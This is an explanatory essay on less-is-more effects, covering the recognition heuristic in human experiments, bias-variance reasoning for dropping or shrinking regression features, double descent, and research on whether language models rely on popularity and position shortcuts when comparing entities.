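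Beaman and colleagues put the size of this effect at 0.06, the same size as the recognition heuristic's effect in their comparison. It falls to 0.03 if someone places items on the correct side of the median only 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is realistic, since participants in an experiment on Belgian cities were correct 69% of the time.

The two rules produce less-is-more effects under different conditions. When people learned names strictly in order of size, the recognition heuristic produced an effect and LINDA did not. When they learned the largest cities first and the smallest next, LINDA produced one. A less-is-more effect in an experiment therefore doesn't prove that people were following recognition. Experimenters who choose topics in which recognition closely tracks size, as many have, would also probably miss the kind of effect LINDA produces.

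### Experiments on people

The question about San Diego and San Antonio is limited evidence because it covers only one pair of cities. Smithson adds that people who read different newspapers may differ in more than the number of names they know. A clean comparison would follow one person as she learns, or compare two people who use the same knowledge in the same way, with one recognising everything the other does and more.

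In one of their larger tests, Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 52 American students 100 comparisons of cities. The students were right 71% of the time on both American and German cities, although they had heard of only about half of the German ones. In another study, German participants returned over four weeks and learned to recognise unfamiliar American city names, and their accuracy fell significantly. This comes close to the design Smithson wants, but the experimenters supplied the new names without any useful facts. The study therefore shows that familiarity with names alone can make recognition a less reliable cue, not that knowing more about cities makes people worse at comparing them.

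Reimer and Katsikopoulos (2004) tested German students in groups of three on all 105 pairs of 15 American cities. They picked out seven pairs of groups with similar validities but different numbers of recognised cities. In five of the seven, the group that recognised fewer cities was more accurate, by 4 percentage points on average. In the other two, the group that recognised more led by 6 and 10 points. Averaged over all seven pairs, the groups that recognised fewer cities led by less than 1 point. If both groups in each pair were equally likely to be more accurate, the group that recognised fewer cities would still win at least five of the seven comparisons 23% of the time.

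Using each group's average n, α and β, the basic formula correctly predicts the winner in six of the seven pairs, including both pairs where knowing more was better. However, its predicted margins in those two pairs are under 1 point, and it badly underestimates some scores. For example, it predicts 68% for one group that scored 83%.

Other experiments found that people did better where they recognised more. Pohl (2006) asked 60 German students about 11 German, 11 Italian and 11 Belgian cities. They were right on 78%, 76% and 75% of the pairs respectively, in the same order as their recognition rates. Pohl took the comparison of German and Italian cities as evidence against the effect, because α exceeded β for the Italian cities (0.82 against 0.74). Katsikopoulos points out that the formula doesn't predict an effect here. The students recognised 9.5 of the Italian cities on average, for which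 the formula gives 76%. They recognised all the German cities, for which β was 0.79, so the theory predicts a higher score for those.

The football forecasts that Pachur and Biele collected for the 2004 European Championship are harder to reconcile with the condition. Experts predicted 77% of the results correctly and laypeople 65%. Among the 79 laypeople, those who recognised more teams made better forecasts (the correlation was 0.34), and the best forecasts came from people who recognised all or nearly all of the teams. Their average α was 0.71 and average β was 0.60, so with constant validities, someone who recognised ten of the 16 teams should have scored about 64% and someone who recognised all of them only 60%.

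Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, attributes the failure to variation in β between people. Someone who has heard of more teams usually also knows more about them. In ten data sets, covering topics from hockey players to company profits, average α was always above average β, but only some of the data sets showed signs of a less-is-more effect. β rose with the number of recognised items, n, in nine of the ten. The correlations were mostly modest, between 0.06 and 0.38, but in simulations they reduced the predicted size of the effect by between 4% and 92% compared with constant validities. A correlation between β and n had much more influence than one between α and n.

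### The dispute over estimating α and β

These correlations depend on how researchers measure the validities. They usually ask participants which items they recognise, sort the pairs by the answers, and calculate α and β from the sorted pairs.

Katsikopoulos objects that these estimates mix several things together when memory is imperfect. Some of the names a participant recognises are false alarms, and some that she doesn't recognise are ones she has forgotten. These proportions change as she experiences more names. He calculated what researchers would measure in six cases where A, B, h and f were all constant. The measured α still correlated with n, with an average absolute correlation of 0.65. A correlation between measured validity and n may therefore be poor evidence of whether people who know more names have better knowledge.

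He proposes working backwards from the measured values to A and B, using assumed rates of hits and false alarms. For the groups of German students he assumed h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, because nobody had measured these rates. Of the seven pairs, this method identified the right winner in five and the wrong one in another, and it gave an impossible value for α in the seventh. The uncorrected formula does at least as well on the same data.

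The published correction for β also seems to be wrong, because it counts twice the pairs in which a participant claims to recognise both names but has experienced only one. In the first group, the correction lowered the measured β from 0.60 to 0.54, but counting these pairs once gives 0.59. The case against the usual estimate of β is therefore weaker than the published figures suggest, at least for people with good memories.

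### Lee's two analyses of the same answers

Plotting each person's accuracy against the number of items they recognise avoids these estimates. Lee (2015) did this in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* with 225 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students compared pairs of cities in Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked which cities they recognised. Each city appeared once, so each student answered 24 to 41 questions per country.

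As a group, the students seemed to meet the conditions for a less-is-more effect. When they recognised only one city of a pair, they chose it ten times as often as the other. Those choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% when they recognised both cities. Accuracy was also higher with one recognised city than with two in all four countries and for 96% of the students. The 74% excludes pairs in which a student chose the unrecognised city over the recognised one, so it is not quite the same as α.

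Students who recognised a moderate number of cities were no more accurate than students who recognised nearly all of them. Accuracy rose slightly with recognition, in roughly a straight line. The data supported this line at least 15 times as strongly as a curve that rises and then falls.

Lee traces the conflict to α, the accuracy of choices that follow recognition. These choices were right about 90% of the time among students who recognised very few or almost all of a country's cities, but only 60% to 70% of the time among those in the middle. Choices based on knowledge were about equally accurate at every level of recognition. People who recognise only a few cities tend to know the biggest, and people who recognise almost all of them tend to miss the smallest. For people in the middle, recognition is less closely related to city size.

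Recognition was thus least accurate for the people who could use it most often. If it were right 74% of the time for everyone, a student who recognised half of a large set of cities would score about 65.5%, compared with 64% for a student who recognised them all. If recognition were right only 65% of the time, the same student would score 61%.

This explains why the middle of the curve has no hump, but not why Lee saw no drop near the top. On the same figures, a student who recognised 90% of the cities, and whose recognition was right 90% of the time, would score 68.5% and should still lose a few points by learning the remaining names. Lee saw no such drop for American cities, which accounted for most of the students with very high recognition. But each student answered only 37 questions about them, and chance alone would typically shift such a score by about 8 points, so a drop this small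 could easily go undetected unless many students were close to full recognition.

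## When does leaving out information help a model fitted to limited data?

The eldest sister in the recognition model scores lower than the middle one because she recognises every city and so can't use recognition as a cue. Adding a feature to a regression equation doesn't remove a cue, but errors in estimating the feature's weight can add more prediction error than the feature removes.

### Bias and variance

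Suppose that someone wants to predict house prices from floor area, age and street noise, and has the details of n houses that have already sold. A linear model assumes that

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

Here y is the price, the x's are the features (all measured as differences from their averages), and the β's are the true coefficients. The noise ε, with variance σ², covers everything the features don't explain. Least squares estimates the coefficients by minimizing the sum of squared errors on the n houses. A different sample of n houses from the same market would give slightly different estimates.

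The expected squared error on a new house has three parts. The first is σ², which no choice of weights can reduce. The second is the squared bias, the error from leaving out real structure, which would remain even if we averaged the predictions over many samples. The third is the variance, the error from fitting chance patterns in one sample.

Psychologists who built prediction equations from test scores ran into this problem early. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) quotes Edward Cureton's 1951 complaint that least squares "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends".

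### The rule for dropping a feature

Suppose a feature has coefficient β and variance v and is uncorrelated with the other features. If the equation leaves it out, each prediction misses the amount βx, where x is the feature's value measured from its mean. The average square of that amount is β²v. This error is all bias, because the equation contains no estimate of β that could vary from sample to sample.

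If the equation keeps the feature, the least-squares estimate b is right on average, so there is no bias. Its variance is about σ²/(nv), because noise scatters the estimate, while more examples or a wider spread of feature values steady it. Each prediction is then off by (b − β)x, and the average square of this is σ²/(nv) × v = σ²/n. Dropping the feature therefore lowers the expected error when

$$\beta^2 v < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

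For example, let β = 0.1 and let both variances equal 1. Leaving the feature out adds 0.01 to the expected error at any sample size. Keeping it adds 0.02 with 50 examples, 0.01 with 100 and 0.005 with 200, so leaving it out reduces expected error only when there are fewer than 100 examples. The difference is small even with 50 examples, where total error is about 1.01 without the feature and 1.02 with it.

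*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) generalizes the rule to correlated features by counting only the part of a feature that the remaining features can't reproduce. If the feature in the example has a correlation of 0.9 with one that stays in the equation, only 19% of its variance is new, and the break-even point rises from 100 examples to about 526. The paper warns against concluding that the equation with the better predictions is the truer one. The shorter equation in the example is false, because it omits a feature whose true coefficient is 0.1, but it predicts better when the equations are fitted to 50 examples.

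### Shrinking instead of dropping

Keeping a feature means using its estimate b, and dropping it means replacing b with zero. It is also possible to use something in between, by multiplying b by a number s from 0 to 1. De Rooij and colleagues credit Richard Darlington with being the first to analyse this in terms of bias and variance, in 1978. If σ_b² is the variance of the estimate, the expected squared error of the shrunken coefficient is

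$$s^2\sigma_b^2 + (1-s)^2\beta^2$$

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The sum is smallest at

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_b^2/\beta^2}$$

which lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless β is zero or the estimate is perfect. In the example above, the best value of s is 1/3 with 50 examples, 1/2 with 100 and 2/3 with 200.

| Error added to predictions | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
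|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Drop the feature | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Shrink it by the best factor | 0.0067 | 0.0050 | 0.0033 |

The best factor and the dropping rule both depend on the true coefficient, which nobody knows in advance, but a poor guess does less harm with shrinking. Halving the estimate adds 0.0075 to the prediction error with 50 examples and 0.0038 with 200, so it beats both keeping and dropping at either sample size. Analysts usually choose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation. They fit the equation to part of the data with various amounts and see which predicts the rest best.

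### When it is safest to lean on one cue

With very little data, another option is to fix the relative weights in advance, most simply by making them equal, and estimate only their overall scale. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *Why recognition is rational*, asked which fixed weights are safest when nobody knows the true coefficients.

The risk of a set of weights is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. The minimax weights minimise the largest risk that any true coefficients of a given overall size could produce. With standardised cues, these are the weights of the combination of cues that varies most from item to item. This makes sense as a cautious choice because that combination is the best single summary of all the cues.

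Suppose now that one cue has a correlation of r with each of p other cues, which have a correlation of r′ with each other. Davis-Stober and colleagues require r > 0 and r′ ≥ 0. When p is at least 2, the minimax weights favour the single cue if and only if r > r′. This condition does not depend on how well the cue predicts the criterion.

With five other cues, r = 0.6 and r′ = 0.25, the single cue gets a weight of 0.57 and each of the others gets 0.37. If the other cues are uncorrelated with each other, the weights are 0.71 and 0.32. With p such cues, the single cue gets √p times the weight of each of the others. The ratio is ten to one when there are 100 of them, although the single cue can then have a correlation of at most 0.1 with each.

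Recognition of German cities comes fairly close to meeting the condition. Davis-Stober and colleagues used data from 25 people who had marked which of 83 cities they recognised. The number of people who recognised a city correlated on average 0.29 with nine facts about it, such as whether it had a university, while the facts correlated on average only 0.11 with each other. The data don't meet the condition exactly, because two of the nine correlations with recognition were negative.

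This is a weaker result than the paper's title may suggest, for several reasons:

- It supports giving one cue extra weight, which is different from ignoring the others. When the other cues are uncorrelated with each other, their squared weights always add up to as much as the squared weight of the single cue.
- When r′ = 0, using recognition alone has the same worst-case risk as using all the other cues with equal weights and ignoring recognition. That is a tie, and when r′ is above zero, recognition alone does worse in their comparison.
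- It protects against the worst case. Someone who has a good idea of which cues matter can do better.
- It concerns distance from the true coefficients. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's model concerns the percentage of correct choices.
- It compares fixed weights with each other. Davis-Stober and colleagues expect such weights to beat ordinary regression when data are limited, and say that regression would win with unlimited data.

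### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, object to a stronger claim, which they quote from Gigerenzer and Brighton, that people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if using them took no effort. They argue that discarding information is never optimal, because a Bayesian with the right prior (the probabilities held before seeing the data) can always use all of it and give weak evidence little weight. Like Good's theorem, this argument requires the agent's probabilities to be right.

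They support the argument by showing that two well-known heuristics, tallying and Take The Best, are extreme cases of Bayesian regression. Tallying picks the option with more cues in its favour. Take The Best, the strategy from the city simulation, decides by a single cue.

Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimise

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\theta\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second is a penalty on large weights. A larger θ shrinks the weights further. Ridge regression gives the same answer as Bayesian regression with a bell-curve prior centred on zero for each weight, and a larger θ corresponds to a narrower curve.

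**Tallying.** Suppose we know the direction of every cue, so that a higher league position, for instance, can only count in a football team's favour. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve of width η, on the known side of zero. If η is large, the data determine the weights and the result is much like ordinary regression. As η approaches zero, the data lose their influence, and the expected size of each weight approaches η√(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights become tiny but equal. A choice between two options depends only on which has the higher weighted total, so using equal weights of any size amounts to counting cues.

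**Take The Best.** Ordinary regression adjusts for overlap between cues. A team's league position and its recent goals carry much of the same information, for example, so regression avoids counting it twice. Heuristics make no such adjustment. Parpart and colleagues therefore built a second model with a prior against it:

1. The model runs one regression for each cue, and all of these regressions predict the same outcome from all the cues.
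2. In each regression, the prior pulls every weight towards zero except the weight of that regression's own cue.
3. With no prior, all the regressions give the ordinary least-squares answer. With an infinitely strong prior, each one uses only its own cue.
4. If that cue made R right and W wrong predictions in training, its weight is then (R − W)/(R + W), which is higher for more valid cues.
5. The model follows whichever regression gives the largest output in either direction. With the infinitely strong prior, this is the regression for the most valid cue that favours one of the options, which is the cue that Take The Best would use.

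If the model instead counts how many regressions favour each option, the same prior leads to a version of tallying that learns the cues' directions from the data. Parpart and colleagues concede that this second model is misspecified, because it treats one outcome as if it were several. The Bayesian guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it, and the argument for its intermediate versions depends on how well they predict.

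### How the intermediate priors did

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. The task was always to predict which of two items ranked higher, such as which of two houses sold for more. The models trained on 10, 20 or 115 of these comparisons and then predicted the rest. The reported results are averages over 1,000 random splits.

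When the cue directions were given in advance, tallying did worse than the version with almost no prior. When the directions were learned from the data, the usual less-is-more effect appeared. After training on 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and Take The Best beat it in 18. But for both models, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme in all 20 data sets.

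Ignoring information often beat a regression with no penalty, as defenders of heuristics had found, but partly using it beat both. However, the best penalty strength for each data set was chosen from about 20 by its score on the test comparisons. Someone with only ten training comparisons would have to choose a strength without seeing those scores, and would probably gain less.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, make this choice less important by shrinking the weights towards those of a heuristic instead of towards zero. If the penalty is too strong, the result is the heuristic, which is a reasonable predictor. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training comparisons, this method did well at every penalty strength, whereas ordinary ridge regression got worse at high ones. Shrinking towards a shuffled set of regression weights did not have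 the same benefit, so the target has to be sensible.

The claim that discarding information is never optimal needs qualification. It is best to drop a feature whose true coefficient is zero, though such a feature adds no information beyond the other features. A Bayesian with a bad prior can also do worse than a heuristic. In their discussion, Parpart and colleagues themselves say, more cautiously, that ignoring information is "rarely, if ever optimal".

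### How to recognise this kind of effect

If a simpler model predicts better because it has less estimation error, its advantage should shrink as the training data grow. The error added by keeping a feature, σ²/n, falls towards zero, while the error from leaving it out stays the same. In Parpart and colleagues' test on house prices, Take The Best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons, but regression predicted better after 100.

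The simpler model's advantage should also disappear, without any new data, if the fuller model is fitted with a well-chosen penalty. In the earlier case, with 50 examples, dropping the feature gives a lower error (0.010) than keeping it at full estimated strength (0.020), but keeping it at a third of that strength gives the lowest error of the three (0.0067).

The recognition effect would pass neither test, because the middle sister's lead doesn't come from estimation error. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix a model trained for the wrong objective either. If a fuller model still does worse after much more training data and careful regularisation, estimation error is probably not the reason.

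### More features than examples

Modern machine learning seems to contradict this, since very large models often predict best. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) contrasts the idea of finding and discarding irrelevant predictors with the idea that models with very many predictors can do better than simple ones.

The simple rule of σ²/n assumes that there are many more examples than features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected error for uncorrelated features that follow a bell curve with variance 1. With p features in the equation and p no larger than n − 2, it is

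$$(\sigma^2+u)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

where u is the sum of the squared coefficients of the features left out. It follows that one more feature is worth adding only if its squared coefficient exceeds (σ² + u)/(n − p − 2), where u now excludes the new feature. With 200 examples and few other features, the feature with a coefficient of 0.1 was worth keeping. If the equation already has 150 features and leaves out no others, the threshold is 1/48, or about 0.021, and the feature is no longer worth adding.

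As the number of weights, p, approaches the number of training examples, n, the expected error becomes infinite. Beyond that point the model is overparameterised, and many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues use the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the error then falls again as p grows. This rise and second fall is called double descent.

One of their examples has 100 features, 40 training examples, true squared coefficients that add up to 1, and a noise variance of 0.04. The model takes the features either in random order or starting with the most important ones. In the second case, the squared coefficients are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formulas give the following expected errors.

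| Features used | 0 | 14 | 20 | 38 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In random order | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| Most important first | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

When the features are added in random order, using 20 is worse than using none, but using all 100 is best. Someone who compared only models with fewer than 40 features would wrongly conclude that extra features always hurt. When the most important features come first, 14 features are best, and leaving out the other 86 reduces the error from 0.67 to 0.12. But putting them in that order requires already knowing which features matter, so the smaller model relies on knowledge that isn't in the 40 examples. A teacher that hides some features from its student could supply this kind of knowledge.

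The error falls beyond 40 features because choosing the smallest weights is a form of shrinkage. Fitting the noise in every example takes huge weights near the peak, but only small ones with 100 features. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and colleagues that the double-descent shape disappears with the best ridge penalty, so the peak comes from fitting without enough regularisation. Their exact formulas are for simple linear models, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends one of these to noisy data. Neither result shows how large a given neural network has to be before its error starts to fall again.

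Double descent also complicates the test of adding more data. In the same example, a model that uses all 100 features has an expected error of 0.67 with 40 training examples, about 4 with 98, and 0.08 with 200. The error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features. A small model could therefore appear to gain an advantage as the data grow, even though estimation error is the only cause. Tuning the penalty is the safer test, because a good penalty also removes the peak.

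## Do language models behave as the recognition model requires?

A language model can take the same kind of test as the three sisters, and researchers can also ask it for the figures behind its choices. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models came from four families (Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral) and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took shortcuts, including choosing the better-known item. These shortcuts often made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right, and learning more facts did not stop them from taking shortcuts.

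### How the comparisons worked

The questions covered ten attributes, including river length, city population, atomic number and the heat of chilli peppers. Lehmann and colleagues took the values for 7,353 entities from Wikidata, a public database, starting with the most popular entities of each kind. They paired each entity twice, once with a random entity from the lower half of the values and once with one from the upper half.

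They then asked each model about each pair in 12 ways. Three wordings asked for the item with the higher value and three for the item with the lower value, and each wording presented the two items in both orders. According to the counts in their appendix, each model answered about 139,000 to 148,000 questions.

To find out what a model knew, they asked separately for each entity's value, for example how many kilometres long a river is. They did this in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. Comparing the estimates for two rivers shows which one the model would have chosen if it had relied on its own figures. This gives three measures:

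- Pairwise accuracy is how often the model's direct answer is right.
- Numerical accuracy is how often its two estimates put the pair in the right order.
- Internal consistency is how often its direct answer agrees with its own estimates.

Numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy in all ten models. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance. Direct answers improved with size, but estimates improved less steadily. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate estimates than some much larger models, but chose the right item less often.

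Two details of Lehmann and colleagues' method make the models' estimates look more accurate than they were. When a reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the truth, and they left out questions for which a model gave no usable number. Llama3-8B gave no usable number in 11% of cases on average, and in 48% for one attribute, so its high numerical accuracy may partly reflect which questions remained. Mistral-7B gave no usable number in less than 1% of cases, so missing numbers can't explain its result.

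### The three shortcuts

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues that might sway a model's direct answer:

- **Popularity:** which entity's pages get more views.
- **Order:** which entity the question mentions first.
- **Co-occurrence:** which name tends to appear in the company of words like "longest" rather than "shortest". They measured this with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used.

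These cues often agree with each other and with the facts. For example, Mount Everest is popular, often appears near the word "tallest", and is the highest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected a subset of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's estimates. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong, so a ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference.

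Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in the position it favoured. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. At the popularity ratios, a model that is right half the time when popularity misleads it would be right 55% to 62.5% of the time when popularity helps. The ratio for the model's own estimates rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

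A simple regression using only the three cues predicted between 59% and 70% of a model's choices, averaged over the attributes. For the smallest models, it predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did.

The strong effect of order departs from the recognition model. Recognition can carry information about a city's size, but always choosing the first item is right exactly half the time, because every pair appeared in both orders.

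### Why the larger models did better

Lehmann and colleagues examined questions on which a model's estimates and the cues favored different answers, comparing those where the model followed its estimates with those where it followed the cues. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their estimates when these were accurate and far apart. The gap between the two estimates was 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed their estimates than when they followed the cues. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only 0.04 standard deviations. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed little sign of relying more on their estimates when these were better.

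This would explain how a larger model with less accurate estimates could still give better answers. The comparison is descriptive, as Lehmann and colleagues note, so it doesn't prove that better selection caused the higher accuracy.

If knowledge means the accuracy of the estimates, this is a less-is-more effect, since some models with worse estimates chose better. However, the cause is the opposite of the one in the recognition model, where the eldest sister scores lower because she knows too much to use the shortcut. Mistral-7B scored lower because it used shortcuts when its own knowledge was better.

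Chain-of-thought prompting, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, reduced the problem when Lehmann and colleagues tried it with the three Qwen3 models. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. The effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect on Qwen3-1.7B.

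In their written reasoning, some models seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to support it, instead of carefully comparing two numbers. In other cases the figures changed when the model reasoned. Asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and the Grand Colombier at 1,686 metres, which is the wrong order. While reasoning, it put them at 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly answered that Mount Davis is lower. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. Some of the gain may therefore come from recalling better numbers, and not just from using the same numbers more often.

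### Is popularity more accurate than the estimates?

In the recognition model, popularity stands in for recognition and the estimates stand in for knowledge. A less-is-more effect would then require popularity to be more accurate than the estimates. Lehmann and colleagues report how often the more popular item in a pair had the higher value.

| Attribute | Entities | Popularity is right |
|---|---|---|
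| Atoms (atomic number) | 118 | 24% |
| Buildings (height) | 1,000 | 50% |
| Mountains (elevation) | 997 | 56% |
| People (social media followers) | 999 | 58% |
| Peppers (heat) | 45 | 61% |
| Rivers (length) | 999 | 61% |
| Universities (students) | 1,000 | 61% |
| Cities (population) | 1,000 | 63% |
| Stadiums (capacity) | 999 | 65% |
| Countries (population) | 196 | 68% |

The average is 57%, or 60% without atoms. Atoms are an exception because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are light. Choosing the less popular element would be right 76% of the time, but atomic numbers were the values on which the models were most accurate.

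The estimates were probably more accurate than popularity on most attributes, at least in the larger models. Those models' direct answers were well above chance, and their estimates were better still. Conflicts between the estimates and the surface cues also support this conclusion. When a model followed the surface cues against its own estimates, its answer was usually wrong, and since there were only two options, the estimates must usually have been right on those questions. However, the surface cues included the order of the options, so these conflicts don't compare knowledge with popularity alone.

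Popularity is most likely to outperform the models' estimates on pairs of people, because every model estimated follower numbers poorly. But popularity was right on only 58% of those pairs, so the estimates would have to be close to chance for popularity to be more accurate. Popularity was most accurate for countries, but large models' estimates of many countries' populations are probably quite good.

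The recognition validity α counts only pairs in which exactly one item is recognised, so none of these percentages measures it. Lehmann and colleagues chose popular entities, and nearly all of their names were probably in a large model's training data. The model would therefore recognise both items in most pairs, and any accuracy that popularity adds on those pairs counts towards β.

Leaving out obscure entities may also make popularity look like a weaker cue than it is. Among residents of Berlin, recognition was right 85% of the time for mountains, compared with 56% for popularity in this study. The study therefore gives no reason to think that α > β for these models, but it can't rule out a recognition effect on pairs with one obscure item.

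### Why learning more does not remove the cue

The eldest sister cannot use recognition as a cue because she has heard of every city. But even when a language model's training data includes every name, some names appear far more often than others, and this difference still affects the model's answers.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often 2,000 entities appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train the OLMo models. The models' judgments of which entities were popular matched these counts better than they matched Wikipedia page views, and the match was closest in the larger models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that larger Qwen2.5 models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately, but that the bias towards popular options stayed strong across a 64-fold range of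 model sizes.

A large model is thus more like the eldest sister after she gets the middle sister's list of names. A model that has both the facts and information about how common each name is should do no worse, provided it weighs the two sensibly. Lehmann and colleagues' smaller models often failed to do so.

Recognition and knowledge also grow together. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity bands and measured the share of known facts about them that each model could recall. For GPT-5.4, this share rose from 24% in the least popular band to 39% in the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar rise, but Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% in every band. If a model knows most about the names that appear most often in its training data, α and β can't be treated as separate constants. Pachur found the same problem in people, whose β tended to rise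 with the number of items they recognised.

### What happens as a model learns

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a single model saved at different points in its training, is better than comparing models from different families. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo-2 models this way in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. Developers rarely publish their models' training data, but OLMo's is public, so Chan and colleagues could count how often each name had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint.

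At each checkpoint they fitted a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each name had appeared so far, its position in the question, and the true values. They then checked how much worse the regression predicted the choices without each of these cues. The models usually went through up to three phases in the same order. They first chose the more frequent name, then mostly chose by position, and finally compared the true values. For country area, only the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters reached the last phase.

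The accuracy figures for country area include some striking falls.

| OLMo-2 model | Early high | Later low | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% (5 billion tokens) | 44.3% (693 billion) | 60.9% |
| 7B | 68.0% (17 billion) | 45.9% (101 billion) | 64.7% |
| 13B | 68.2% (17 billion) | 53.4% (51 billion) | 74.4% |
| 32B | 61.5% (17 billion) | 54.3% (26 billion) | 84.5% |

After reading over 100 times as much text, the 1-billion-parameter model was 22 points less accurate. The three phases suggest that it switched from choosing the more frequent country name to choosing by position, although the decline looks like the right-hand side of the recognition curve. The frequency of a country's name has a correlation of 0.62 with its area when both are on a logarithmic scale. If both followed a bell curve on that scale, choosing the more frequent name would be right about 71% of the time,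 which is close to the early peaks. Choosing by position is right 50% of the time. The true values had almost no influence on the model's choices at any stage. Its accuracy also fell below 50%, which position alone can't explain.

The early preference for frequent names is cruder than the recognition heuristic, which lets a person choose the unrecognised item when recognised items tend to have low values. At its first public checkpoint, OLMo-2 32B's choices depended most on frequency in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison tasks. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

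Chan and colleagues also trained small models (163 million parameters) on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase was much weaker in these models. This supports the idea that the cue comes from exposure, much as Goldstein and Gigerenzer traced people's recognition of cities to newspaper coverage. But selecting text to even out the counts also changes its subject matter, which may explain part of the result.

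### How to measure recognition in a model

Popularity and mention counts indicate how often a name probably appeared in a model's training data, but they do not measure whether the model recognises it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, developed a direct measure of recognition called NameRank. They gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people, projects and other entities, each with a short description such as a person's role and field. The models were asked for information about each entity and told to answer "unknown" if they did not recognise the name.

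Another model then judged each answer, counting the entity as recognised only if the answer included a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or inferred from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that recognised it. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12 on average, working researchers 0.40 and named machine-learning methods 0.92.

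Confident fabrication scores close to zero on this test. When Li and Shi ran it on people and things they had invented, the scores were at most 0.02, except for invented papers, which scored 0.06 because their titles made some facts easy to guess.

The recognition model requires a yes-or-no result for one language model and one name, not the average over 36 language models. NameRank is also too strict for this purpose, because a person can recognise a city's name without knowing anything about the city. A test that requires a language model to recall a fact measures knowledge as well as recognition.

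A multiple-choice test avoids some of this problem. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models that failed to produce an item could still pick it out from four options, and used made-up words to estimate how often they would succeed without stored knowledge. After this correction, failures in which the model recognised the item outnumbered those in which it did not by 7.6 to 1 in English and 2.6 to 1 in Chinese. The ratios were lower under stricter scoring. A test that relies on recall could therefore miss many names that a model recognises.

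### A test across checkpoints

No study appears to have estimated α, β and Smithson's c₁ on the same pairs across the checkpoints of one model. Chan and colleagues come closest, but they measured which cues predict a model's choices, not how often the recognised item is the right answer when only one of the pair is recognised. Countries would be a poor choice for this test because even the least common one appeared 26 times in the small training runs, whereas some of the people on Chan and colleagues' list never appeared.

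A researcher with access to a model's checkpoints and training data could run the test as follows:

1. Choose one attribute and a fixed list of N entities, from famous to very obscure. Use every pair, in both orders, and ask for both the higher and the lower value.
2. At each checkpoint, test whether the model recognises each name, using a multiple-choice test with invented names as a control. Repeat the analysis with stricter and looser pass marks, since recognition is graded.
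3. Ask for each entity's value separately, and record which item in each pair the estimates favour.
4. Sort the pairs by whether the model recognises neither item, one or both. Calculate α from the pairs with one recognised item and β from the estimates on pairs with two.
5. Find a later checkpoint that recognises all N names. Calculate c₁ as the accuracy of its estimates on the pairs in which the earlier checkpoint recognised only one item.
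6. Compare the direct answers of both checkpoints on each group of pairs.

This is easier to do with a model than with a person, because the later checkpoint has already learned the missing names and facts. The training data also show which names had appeared in training by each checkpoint. Together with the invented names, this record would give the hit and false-alarm rates that Katsikopoulos had to assume for his groups of students.

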